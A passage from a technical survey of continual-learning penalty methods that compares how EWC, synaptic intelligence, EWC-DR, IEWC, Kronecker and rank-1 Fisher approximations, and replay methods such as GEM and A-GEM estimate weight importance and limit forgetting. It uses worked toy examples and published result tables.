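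The table supports a weaker claim than Benzing's conclusion that the bias, and not the path integral, explains the method's performance. Without the bias, the method still reached 96.3% on permuted digits, whereas the best uniform penalty that Benzing tried reached 88%. On the photographs, it was only 0.6 points behind EWC. The path integral is therefore a reasonable measure of importance by itself, and the noise is a slightly better one. The digit results also come from three runs, with settings chosen on the test images. But the original explanation doesn't account for most of what the method stores, and following the advice to correct for noise by lowering c means treating the useful part as an error.

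*Correlation of the importances of neural network weights* (Kutalev, 2022) found a similar relationship in a smaller network trained on ten permutations. The importances from synaptic intelligence and from the Fisher information correlated above 0.75 in every layer. Kutalev also tested a very different measure, the total signal that passes through each weight. It correlated at about 0.6 with the others near the input and negatively at the output layer. He reports that it still prevents forgetting about as well, so two methods can perform similarly on permuted digits even if they assign importance differently.

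Noise is useful only if it reflects the task. In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) studied networks that learn to recognise emotions from electrical brain recordings, one person after another. Muscles and heartbeats disturb the recordings, and these disturbances add to the batch noise and enter ω squared. Adam's running average responds slowly, so a sudden spike inflates ω before the division by √v can compensate. Networks trained with EWC, synaptic intelligence or a third penalty method all forgot less than networks with plain training, but none did significantly better on people they had not yet seen.

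### What a real synapse could compute

Zenke and colleagues argued that an artificial weight is a single number, while a real synapse has complex internal chemistry that may help it keep memories. They did not claim that biological synapses use synaptic intelligence. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, find it hard to see how a synapse could compute the Fisher information, which requires a separate phase after learning. Synaptic intelligence needs only local information. Under gradient descent, a synapse could estimate its ω by adding up the squares of its own changes, but this estimate is biased because the sum includes the noise.

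The closest biological parallel Zenke and Laborieux describe is the synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis, in which learning first leaves a temporary tag on a synapse. The change lasts only if the synapse then captures certain proteins, whose release depends on a triggering event. The running ω resembles the tag, and the end-of-task update resembles the capture. The parallel is weakest at the task boundary, because everyday experience often changes gradually, as when a driver passes from mountains into desert. Zenke and Laborieux also note that people learn more slowly with age but rarely lose the ability to learn altogether, unlike a network whose weights have stiffened. Experiments have yet to settle whether real synapses track their own importance.

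## Estimating which weights matter: comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A rough ranking of the weights seems to be enough on permuted digits, but the quality of the importance estimate matters more on harder tasks. Even for EWC, researchers have not agreed on one way to compute this estimate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code and gave few details about how to compute the Fisher information, so other researchers wrote their own procedures. Gido van de Ven compared five of them in a 2025 article for ICLR Blogposts.

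### Five versions of the Fisher information

The yes-or-no model in the derivation of EWC gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its squared gradient was 0.04 for "yes" and 3.24 for "no". The five versions treat such an input differently:

- The exact version computes the gradient for every possible label and weights each square by the label's probability, which gives 0.36. It needs one gradient per class for every example.
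- A cheaper exact version does the same for only 500 randomly chosen examples.
- The sampled version draws one label from the network's predictions. It gives 0.04 nine times out of ten and 3.24 otherwise, which is right on average but noisy.
- The empirical version uses the label in the data. If that label is "yes", it gives 0.04, a ninth of the exact value.
- The batched version also uses the labels in the data, but combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −3 should contribute an average square of 9. Here they cancel and contribute nothing.

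The batched version probably exists because PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, returns one combined gradient per batch. Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, use this version, so Van de Ven suspects that it is the most common one in published comparisons.

The test used split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, each with five tasks of two classes and a separate output head per task. Each version used the λ that worked best for it from a wide range, and the scores are averages over 30 runs.

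| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Total training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched empirical | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 s |

On CIFAR-10, even the worst version scores almost 14 points higher than plain training, and the best scores another 1.6 points higher. Van de Ven calls the exact version substantially better, which slightly overstates the difference. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the runs are independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error. The result for 500 examples is more useful in practice, because using 500 examples scores within 0.3 points of the full computation and adds only 41 seconds to plain training.

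On split MNIST, the versions of the importance estimate perform equally well only because λ was set separately for each. The batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, largely because most code averages the loss over a batch. If 128 gradients are unrelated and centred on zero, the square of their average is about 1/128 of their average square. λ must then be about 128 times larger to give the same penalty, and larger still if the labels in the data produce smaller gradients than sampled labels would. A λ copied from a paper that used another version can therefore leave the network almost unprotected or nearly frozen. Van de Ven advises researchers to state which version they used and to tune λ themselves.

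When the Fisher information is estimated by squaring a combined gradient, the bias comes mainly from using the labels in the data rather than from combining the gradients. *Fishers for Free?* explains that if the labels are instead drawn from the model's own predictions, the products of different examples' gradients average out to zero, so the combined square, suitably rescaled, is an unbiased estimate.

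### How well-learned examples lose their protection

In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient for a weight is the error at its output (the predicted probability minus the correct value) times the signal coming into the weight. The weight's importance is therefore proportional to the squared error. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the label from the data produces an error of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.0001. Under the true Fisher information, the label is correct 99 times in 100, and the other time the squared error is about 0.98. The average squared error is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.0099, which is 99 times as large.

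Chaudhry and colleagues had recommended the empirical version because a well-trained network's predictions should match the labels, which would make the two versions similar. The versions agree if the network's confidence is accurate. Out of 100 examples with a predicted probability of 0.99, one should have a different label, and that example contributes 0.98 of the total importance of 0.99. But a network that trains for long enough usually gets all 100 right if they are training examples. The total is then 0.01, so EWC with the empirical version gives less protection to tasks the network has learned better.

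Noisy data may reduce the problem, because a network can't fit them perfectly. In the brain recordings that Peire and colleagues studied, the empirical Fisher information came close to the true Fisher information once the sample reached about 500 examples. They add that the true Fisher information can approximate the curvature poorly if noise keeps the network from converging or the model doesn't suit the data. The true Fisher information also shrinks as the network grows more confident, though more slowly than the empirical version.

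Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the empirical version without any reference to curvature. Let δ be the change in the weights and gₙ the gradient of the loss on old example n. The loss on that example changes by about gₙ·δ. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives

(λ/2) × average of (gₙ·δ)²,

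which is the EWC penalty with the full empirical Fisher matrix. EWC in this form therefore holds the loss on each old example steady, to a first approximation. An example that the network has learned well sits on a flat part of the loss, where small changes in the weights make no difference, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Training on a new task can still move the weights far enough for the network to forget it.

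### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose a repair that changes one line of code. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or *logit*, zₖ for each class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Their method, EWC-DR, trains the network normally. When a task ends, it measures importance in three steps:

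1. Run the task's examples through the network and flip the sign of every logit.
2. Compute the usual loss with the true labels.
3. Square the gradients and add them to each weight's importance.

Flipping the signs makes the most likely answer the least likely, so the examples the network classifies correctly with the most confidence now produce the largest errors. For example, if there are 100 classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the others, the flip raises the squared error at the correct output from 0.0001 to almost 1. The squared error at each wrong output after the flip is about 0.0001.

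Liu and Chang also compare EWC-DR with memory aware synapses (MAS), which measures how much the overall size of the logits changes when a weight changes. Vanishing errors don't affect MAS, but it also protects weights that produce large negative logits, which have little effect on the probabilities. For the training images of one CIFAR-100 class, Liu and Chang added up the importance of the last-layer weights connected to that class's output. The total was 0.2 for EWC, 25 for MAS and 41 for EWC-DR. For the weights connected to the output of one of the wrong classes, the total was 18 for MAS and 11 for EWC-DR.

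The reversal doesn't always avoid this unnecessary protection. If three classes have logits of 5, 0 and −5 and the first is correct, the squared errors after the reversal are 1.00, 0.00 and 0.99, so the least likely class gets almost as much protection as the correct one. The problem is smaller when many wrong classes have similar scores.

Liu and Chang trained a standard image network from scratch in the class-incremental setting, without storing images from earlier tasks. The table gives accuracy on all classes after the last task. ImageNet-Subset has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

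| Sequence | EWC | Online EWC | Synaptic intelligence | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 14.6% | 29.7% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100: 20 tasks of 5 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-Subset: 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 5.8% | 16.1% | 4.8% | 13.7% | 58.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet: 100 classes, then 5 tasks of 20 | 9.7% | 27.0% | 7.5% | 25.5% | 38.2% |

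EWC-DR did best in all four comparisons, but its largest leads came on sequences that begin with half of the classes, where the score depends mostly on retaining the first task. With 20 equal tasks, EWC-DR reached 18% accuracy, while EWC reached 5.5%, roughly what a network would score if it knew only the last five classes.

The size of the gap may also depend on λ. Liu and Chang used PyCIL, whose standard EWC uses the batched version, and the importances in their example are almost 200 times larger under EWC-DR. If both methods used similar values of λ, EWC's penalty was far weaker. They show that EWC-DR's accuracy on one CIFAR-100 sequence peaks at a λ of 10,000 to 20,000 and declines gradually on either side, but the best value for EWC could be much higher.

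They also tested the two methods on a pretrained network that answers questions about images, which learned four datasets in sequence. Average accuracy after the last one was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR. On the second dataset, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. Both methods learned each new dataset equally well, so EWC-DR forgot less than EWC without losing plasticity here.

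### Dividing by the slope

Wiest's own repair, improved EWC or IEWC, follows from the derivation above. If moving the weights changes the loss on an old example by a small amount, the network's output may have moved a little way up a steep slope or a long way along a nearly flat one. EWC records only the change in the loss. IEWC divides by the slope to estimate how far the output moved away from the set of outputs with the same loss. Each example's squared gradient becomes

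gₙ² / (sₙ + τ),

where sₙ is the sum of the squared errors over all the outputs and τ is a small damping constant.

With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for the correct one, the errors are −0.01 and 0.01, and their squares sum to s = 0.0002. The correct output's share of s is 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5. At a probability of 0.5, the errors are −0.5 and 0.5, and the share is again 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Without damping, the two examples therefore count equally, whereas under EWC the uncertain one counts 2,500 times as much. Wiest sets the damping term τ to 1% of the median s to avoid dividing zero by zero. An example with an s far below τ still loses its protection, so the repair is incomplete for a network that fits some examples almost perfectly.

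The division also limits the influence of mislabelled examples, which have large errors because the network's predictions differ from their labels. In a small two-class network with 5% of its labels flipped, the flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% under IEWC. On CIFAR-100 with a quarter of the training labels flipped, final accuracy fell from 56% to 28% with EWC, from 59% to 46% with EWC-DR and from 60% to 53% with IEWC.

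Unlike reversed logits, the division works for any differentiable loss, so Wiest could test it outside classification. The table below shows the best results from a search over settings, which were chosen using those same scores. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 kinds of object, and a pretrained image model learned them in ten tasks. TRACE is a collection of language tasks, and a language model with three billion weights learned three of them. In the segmentation test, a network learned to outline 15 kinds of object and then five more. The score measures how well its outlines overlap with the true ones.

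| Test | Plain training | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 29.0% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| TRACE, average score | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Segmentation, overlap | 9.2% | 9.5% | 30.8% | 46.8% |

EWC-DR trails EWC by three points on ImageNet-R, although it beat EWC by up to 53 points in Liu and Chang's tests. Differences in training and tuning could explain this. Liu and Chang trained whole networks from scratch for at least 180 epochs per task, long enough to fit the training images closely and make EWC's importances vanish. On ImageNet-R, Wiest trained only a small set of added weights in a model that already recognised images well. Wiest also tuned λ separately for each method, choosing 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR, which compensates for a difference in overall scale. The three-point gap may also be noise, since EWC's accuracy varied by about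 3.4 points between runs.

Wiest then ran a stricter comparison, choosing λ on validation data from five fixed values and using the test data only once. It included IEWC and MAS but not EWC-DR. Across ten orderings of the ImageNet-R classes, EWC reached 64.2% and IEWC 66.2%, a gain of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). EWC with sampled labels reached 64.8%, and MAS only 46.0%, although MAS had beaten EWC in most of Liu and Chang's tests. The true gain from IEWC could be larger or smaller, because EWC and IEWC both did best at the highest λ in the grid, and the protocol ruled out higher values.

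The penalties showed no benefit in the stricter comparison on TRACE. The model learned three tasks (stance detection in Chinese, science questions and arithmetic problems) in all six possible orders.

| Method on TRACE | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.0% |
| EWC, empirical | 57.0% |
| EWC, sampled labels | 57.6% |
| MAS | 56.5% |
| IEWC | 56.9% |
| All tasks trained together | 63.9% |

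Plain training scored seven points below joint training, which left room for improvement. A variant of IEWC that gives more weight to examples with unusual gradients had scored 62.7% in the earlier search and almost stopped forgetting, but it scored 56.5% in the stricter test. The two tests differ in more than the choice of λ, because Wiest had also replaced a dataset whose validation and test files turned out to be identical. The drop is still a good reason to distrust scores from settings chosen on the test data, which include many of the results for penalty methods.

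### What the diagonal leaves out

All of these repairs still store one importance per weight. The two-weight model can show what that costs. Suppose task A's curvature around (1, 1) is no longer 10 and 0.1 along the two weights, but the matrix

[[5, −4.9], [−4.9, 5]].

The off-diagonal entries mean that a change in one weight can make up for a change in the other. The curvature is 0.1 when both weights move by the same amount in the same direction, and 9.9 when they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. This is nearly the same valley as before, turned by 45 degrees.

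Task B still has the loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², so it pushes both weights down together, which raises the loss on A only slightly. With the full matrix as the penalty, the weights end near (0.05, 0.05), and the losses on A and B add up to 0.095. EWC uses only the two 5s on the diagonal, so it resists this movement 50 times too strongly. The weights stop near (0.71, 0.71), and the total loss is 1.03. Nearly all of that loss is on B, so the problem is poor learning of B rather than forgetting of A.

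Tuning λ can hide the mistake. With λ = 0.02, the diagonal penalty has the right strength for B and matches the full matrix exactly. But a different second task, with the loss ½(θ₁ − θ₂ − 2)², pushes the weights apart in the direction that matters for A.

| Penalty | Total loss, task B | Total loss, task that pushes the weights apart |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.095 | 1.66 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
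| Diagonal, λ = 0.02 | 0.095 | 8.98 |

No single λ suits both tasks, because the diagonal penalty is equally stiff in every direction. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on forgetting that grows with the number of weights when a method keeps only the diagonal. This limit doesn't show how much a network forgets in practice, but it explains why they try to account for the off-diagonal terms. Their method stores the diagonal Fisher information and feeds the penalty into the activity of the network's units as it learns. The units influence each other until the activity settles, and the resulting weight updates approximately reflect the full Fisher matrix without storing it.

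### Two small matrices per layer

The best-established way to store some of the missing terms is the Kronecker product that Ritter and colleagues used in 2018. One of its two small matrices describes how a layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change. For a single example, the product is exact. Over a whole dataset, the method averages each matrix separately and multiplies the averages, which assumes the two matrices vary independently across examples. It also ignores interactions between weights in different layers.

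They tested it on 50 permutations of the MNIST digits, using a deliberately small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. With the Kronecker product, average accuracy stayed above 90% over all 50 tasks, close to that of a network trained on all of them together. The diagonal methods, including EWC and synaptic intelligence, did substantially worse. Huszár's single anchor also helped, mainly with the diagonal, but the choice of curvature mattered more.

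The Kronecker version worked best at λ = 3. In the Bayesian derivation, λ should be 1, so Ritter and colleagues treat a large departure from 1 as a sign of a poor approximation. At λ = 3, the network did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. They found no λ that gave this balance with the diagonal version.

De Haan and colleagues share the worry that an old task's curvature goes out of date as the weights move. In the same experiment, Ritter and colleagues recomputed the curvature of every old task at the latest weights, which requires the old data, and accuracy hardly changed. On permuted digits, at least, out-of-date curvature seems to matter much less than missing off-diagonal terms.

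*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) also describes the Kronecker approximation as significantly better than the diagonal, citing earlier work.

### One direction instead of one number per weight

A penalty can also keep only the few directions in which the old task's loss rises fastest. In the rotated two-weight example, a penalty with curvature 9.9 along the steep direction and none along the other lets training on B reach (0, 0). The total loss there is 0.100, slightly more than the 0.095 with the full matrix. Storing each direction takes one number per weight, as storing the diagonal does.

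*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work in real networks, since it finds that one to six directions account for 50–90% of forgetting. The number may grow with the problem, though, because the paper's theory predicts that when only the last layer trains, the number of vulnerable directions increases in proportion to the number of classes.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, kept a single direction. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and it learns by predicting the noise in corrupted images. When an image is almost pure noise, the right prediction is close to a rescaled copy of the input. Wang and colleagues show that the gradients for different images then point in nearly the same direction, so the mean gradient μ describes most of the empirical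 Fisher matrix. Their penalty is

(λ/2) c (μ·(θ − θ∗))²,

where c is a single number that sets the scale.

In a model small enough that the full matrix could be computed, the largest curvature was usually ten to a hundred times the next largest. The diagonal approximation had a relative error of almost 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as an all-zero matrix would have.

They then trained larger models to generate images of new classes, with five tasks from CIFAR-10 and 20 tasks from a reduced-size ImageNet. Some runs also used replay, in which a frozen copy of the earlier model generates old images and the current model learns to match the copy's noise predictions on them. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Forgetting is the average increase in this distance after a task.

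| Method | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: forgetting | ImageNet: distance | ImageNet: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 115.4 | 72.5 | 265.9 | 67.9 |
| Diagonal EWC | 128.6 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Replay | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 EWC | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
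| All classes together | 23.3 | – | 11.7 | – |

Without replay, neither penalty helped on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suggest that the good weights for different tasks were too far apart, and that replay brought them closer together. With replay, the rank-1 penalty reduced forgetting a good deal further, while the diagonal penalty made the images worse on both datasets. But all the runs used the same λ of 15,000, and the two penalties differ in scale, so the diagonal penalty might have done better if tuned separately.

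Adding directions didn't help. Versions with two to five directions scored between 55.6 and 60.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5 for one. These versions found their directions with a different, iterative procedure that may not have converged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of directions.

The method depends on how diffusion models train. In the late, noisy steps, a single direction explained about 99% of the variation in the gradients. In another kind of image generator, whose loss has an extra term, a single direction explained about 50%. The mean gradient is also zero at an exact minimum, so the estimate works only if training stops slightly short of that point. These results give no evidence that one direction would be enough for a classifier.

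### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Adam's running average of squared gradients is a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal. *Fishers for Free?* tests whether EWC can use this average, which it calls the "Squisher". Unlike the usual empirical Fisher, the Squisher squares the average gradient of each batch, like the batched version above, and includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights had other values. With Adam's default setting, about 63% of the running average comes from the last 1,000 steps.

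| Test, with the task known | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average, rescaled | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.6% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.6% | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 75.3% | 61.8% |

The paper describes the recycled average as slightly better than the Fisher information, but the average scored slightly lower in all three tests. This loss is small compared with the time saved. Computing the Fisher information one example at a time took about 21 minutes in total for split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours for permuted MNIST, whereas loading and rescaling Adam's average took less than a second.

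λ has to be rescaled because averaging over a batch shrinks the squared gradients. The recommended starting point is to multiply it by the number of examples that the ordinary Fisher computation would have used. Without rescaling, the λ tuned for the Fisher information gave 61.5% accuracy on split CIFAR-100, no better than training without a penalty. Shortening Adam's average so that the last 20 steps or so dominated it also lowered accuracy, to 72.8%.

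Adam's recycled average did worse than the Fisher information in a harder test, where each permutation's digits counted as new classes. EWC scored 48.3% with the Fisher information and 29.6% with Adam's average, while plain training scored 46.7%. The average may also be unreliable if a network has trained only briefly. In a separate experiment on merging several trained models into one, it did better than the Fisher information when the models had finished training, but worse when they came from earlier checkpoints.

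## Streams in which each example is seen once

Adam's running average was a poor guide to importance in models that had trained only briefly, and a strict single pass, with one update per example, trains a network briefly on every task. EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence were all developed in experiments with many passes through each task's data. In a strict stream, the network may not reach a minimum by the end of each task, and it may not be possible to revisit the data, know when a task has ended, or rerun the sequence with another penalty strength.

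### An anchor in the wrong place

EWC leaves the slope of the old task's loss out of its penalty because the slope is zero at a minimum. Take one weight θ and a task A with loss ½·4(θ − 1)², which has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 4. The weight starts at 0, where the slope is −4. If A's stream holds a single example and the step size is 0.125, one update moves the weight to 0.5, and then A is over. Measured from that point, A's loss is exactly

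0.5 − 2(θ − 0.5) + 2(θ − 0.5)².

EWC with λ = 1 keeps the last term and drops the middle one, which still points towards 1. Its penalty is therefore lowest at 0.5, as if that were the best value for A.

Synaptic intelligence has the same anchor, and it also makes the importance of a weight that stops halfway three times too large, as the formula for incomplete training showed. It therefore pulls three times as hard towards the wrong value. The table shows where the weight ends after the network fully learns a second task, B, which also has curvature 4.

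| Minimum of B | Joint training on A and B | EWC, λ = 1 | Synaptic intelligence, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 |

In the middle row the two tasks have the same optimal weight, yet the penalty meant to protect A keeps the weight away from the value where A's loss is zero. EWC ends 0.25 too low in every row. No single λ corrects this, because matching joint training would require an infinite λ in the first row, zero in the second and 0.5 in the third.

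A learner could in principle store the slope as well. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the missing distance, 2/4 = 0.5, and moving the anchor that far puts it at 1, which makes the penalty exact. In a real network, the slope estimate would be noisy and many curvatures would be close to zero, so the division could move the anchor far from any weights the network has ever had.

The distance left to the minimum after one pass depends on the step size, the curvature and the amount of data. For plain gradient descent on convex losses, Cao and colleagues showed that one pass over n examples reduces the expected squared distance to the task's minimum to at most (1 − γμ)ⁿ times its initial value, plus a noise term that extra data doesn't remove. Here γ is the step size and μ is a lower limit on the curvature. For a single weight without noise, 100 updates with a step size of 0.01 leave 37%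 of the distance if the curvature is 1, and 90% if it is 0.1. Weights with very low curvature have little effect on the task's loss, and weights with high curvature get close to the minimum within the pass. If all weights start equally far from the minimum, those with a curvature of about 0.5 contribute the most remaining loss in this example.

### Measuring importance without a second look

A learner on a strict stream could store a sample of each task for EWC's extra pass at the end of that task, then discard it so that storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Van de Ven's comparison suggests that 500 examples are enough for this pass. But a learner with room for 500 examples could also replay them, and replay has worked with far fewer.

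The other option is to collect squared gradients during training, as synaptic intelligence does with its running sum and as the recycled Adam average does for EWC. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, the 2018 paper that defined intransigence, introduced a variant called EWC++ that works this way. At each update it blends the Fisher values from the current batch into a single running average:

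F ← αF_batch + (1 − α)F.

Averaging the Fisher information during training removes the extra pass, but part of the average is computed with older weights, from when the network was less sure of its answers. In the yes-or-no model, the Fisher information is 1 when both answers have a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.36 when one has a probability of 0.9. The earlier, larger values may help, since importance measured at the end of training shrinks as the network becomes confident.

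Choosing α is harder, because its effect depends on the length of the task. With batches of ten, a task of 2,500 images lasts 250 updates and one of 55,000 images lasts 5,500. If α = 0.001, 78% of the average still comes from earlier tasks after the short task, so the new task gets little protection. After the long task only 0.4% comes from earlier tasks, which have then lost nearly all their protection. EWC++ also still needs a task boundary to mark when the weights are copied as a new anchor.

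Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, object to using Fisher values computed at old weights, because the weights may have changed a lot since then. They recompute the Fisher information at the current weights from each new batch, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The learner estimates the penalty directly, including the off-diagonal terms, and stores only the weights from the end of each earlier task. They report that this clearly outperformed existing penalty methods on three graph datasets, with new classes in every task.

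The new batches contain no data from old tasks, though, so their Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's answers are on the new inputs. In the two-weight model, B's curvature matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. A penalty with this matrix around (1, 1), at the same strength as EWC with λ = 1, resists the change that B requires and does not penalize changes in the difference between θ₁ and θ₂. Training on B then ends at (0.5, 0.5) with a loss of 1.26 on A, compared with 0.16 under EWC. This is an extreme case, and the method should do better when old and new tasks depend on the weights in similar ways.

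### Twenty tasks in one pass

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed *gradient episodic memory*, or GEM, for the strict setting. The learner stores some examples from each task. At every update, it computes the gradient g on the new batch and a separate gradient on each old task's stored examples. If a small step along g would raise the loss on any old task, the learner replaces g with the closest direction that wouldn't.

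Suppose GEM keeps A's two examples in the two-weight model. At (1, 1), A's gradient is zero, so GEM doesn't change the first step on B, which moves the weights to (0.8, 0.8). There B's gradient is (1.6, 1.6) and A's is (−2, −0.02). These conflict, so GEM removes the conflicting part of B's gradient, leaving (−0.02, 1.58). From then on, θ₁ hardly moves and θ₂ keeps falling. With small steps, the weights end near (0.95, −0.95), where the loss is zero on B and 0.20 on A. GEM finds the same kind of solution as EWC without estimating which weight matters more.

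The main comparison on digits used the sequence of 20 rotations, with 1,000 images each, on which extra passes had increased forgetting in plain training. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and batches of ten gave 100 updates per task. The table shows final average accuracy and backward transfer (in points).

| Method | Accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer, one pass | Accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
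|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 53% | −8 | 43% | −40 |
| 20 separate small networks | 56% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| EWC | 55% | −19 | 61% | −11 |
| GEM | 86% | +5 | 89% | −2 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 83% | – | 89% | – |

After one pass, EWC was two points ahead of plain training and one point behind 20 separate networks with five units per hidden layer. Extra passes helped EWC, and its lead over plain training grew to 18 points with five passes. This is consistent with the idea that training needs to get close to a minimum before EWC anchors the weights.

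In the one-pass runs, EWC also lost more accuracy on old tasks than plain training did, probably because it used a higher learning rate. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned the rate for each method, and the best value was 0.01 for EWC and 0.003 for plain training. EWC therefore learned each new task better, reaching about 73% accuracy just after training compared with 61% for plain training, so its accuracy could fall further.

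GEM's large lead is partly due to how much data it was allowed to store. Its memory held 5,120 digits, about a quarter of the stream, and it used every stored digit from earlier tasks at every update. Although new examples passed through only once, a digit kept from the first task took part in up to 1,900 later updates. EWC also had an episodic memory in these experiments, presumably to compute its Fisher information. With less storage, GEM did worse but still respectably. On 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, its accuracy was 65.4% with 5,120 stored images and 48.7% with 200, or two per class.

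GEM stores examples but still trained faster than EWC on the rotated digits, taking 135 seconds against 169. Plain training took 11 seconds. Each batch held only ten images, so applying EWC's penalty to every weight at each update was a large part of the computation.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, simplified GEM and tested it on longer streams. Their version, A-GEM, draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes one reference gradient r for all the old tasks together. If g·r is negative, it replaces g with

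g − (g·r / r·r) r.

A-GEM keeps the average loss on old tasks from rising, whereas GEM does this for each old task separately. A-GEM trained about 100 times faster than GEM and used a tenth of the memory, with similar average accuracy. GEM forgot slightly less in the worst case, because A-GEM lets one old task get worse if the others improve enough.

The four streams were permuted digits, CIFAR-100 classes, 200 bird species and 50 kinds of animal. The learner saw each training image once, in batches of ten, and was told each image's task during both training and testing. A-GEM and GEM far outperformed the penalty methods on the digits and on CIFAR-100. EWC and similar methods, including synaptic intelligence, did only slightly better than plain training. Chaudhry and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that EWC needs several epochs and a network much larger than the tasks require.

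A-GEM's memory held 250 images per task for the digits, about as many as GEM's, though each task now had some 55,000 images instead of 1,000. For CIFAR-100 it held only 65 of each task's 2,500 images, but the reference batch could contain 1,300 stored images, compared with ten new ones. One-pass comparisons of this kind therefore let replay methods process old data many more times than penalty methods do. They fairly show what a small memory can do, but not how a penalty would perform if the learner spent the same computation on extra updates for the current task.

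The streams must also cause enough forgetting for a penalty to make a difference. Cao and colleagues trained a small network in one pass on six tasks without protection. With 1,500 images per digit permutation, final accuracy was 72.5% and backward transfer was +3 points. With 5,000 images per permutation, accuracy was 57.9% and backward transfer was −15.6 points. On tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes, the network lost 18 points even with 1,500 images per task. Their upper bound on forgetting grows with the distance between the minima of different tasks and with the noise that accumulates over more updates. The bound applies only to plain gradient descent, so it can't be used to predict how much a penalty would help.

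Recent work on online learning often builds on replay. In *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing which stored examples to replay. A language model that learned 15 text-classification tasks in sequence finished with a score of 0.415 without replay and 0.661 with ordinary replay from a memory of 300 examples, or 20 per task. A memory of 3,000 examples gave 0.641, which is no better given the variation between runs, so a larger memory doesn't necessarily help when the learner can replay only a little at each step.

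### Choosing λ before the stream begins

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned EWC on rotated digits by searching over seven learning rates and ten values of λ. Each of the 70 combinations needs its own run through the whole sequence. They searched in this way for every method and reported the best result. A learner that sees each example once can't do this, because the stream has ended by the time the results show that λ was wrong.

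Guessing is risky because the best value ranged from 1,000 for rotated digits to 3 for permuted digits and 1 for the CIFAR-100 classes. The first two sequences used the same network and the same handwritten images, but their best values differed by a factor of more than 300. GEM's best learning rate, memory size and one further constant were the same on all three sequences.

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a protocol that uses separate tasks for tuning and learning. They split each stream of 20 tasks into three for tuning and 17 for training and evaluation. The learner can go through the first three any number of times, with a different setting each time. It then starts again from scratch with the setting that gave the highest average accuracy and makes a single pass over the other 17. This is reasonable when similar tasks are available in advance, as they might be for a company that adapts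 the same product to one customer after another.

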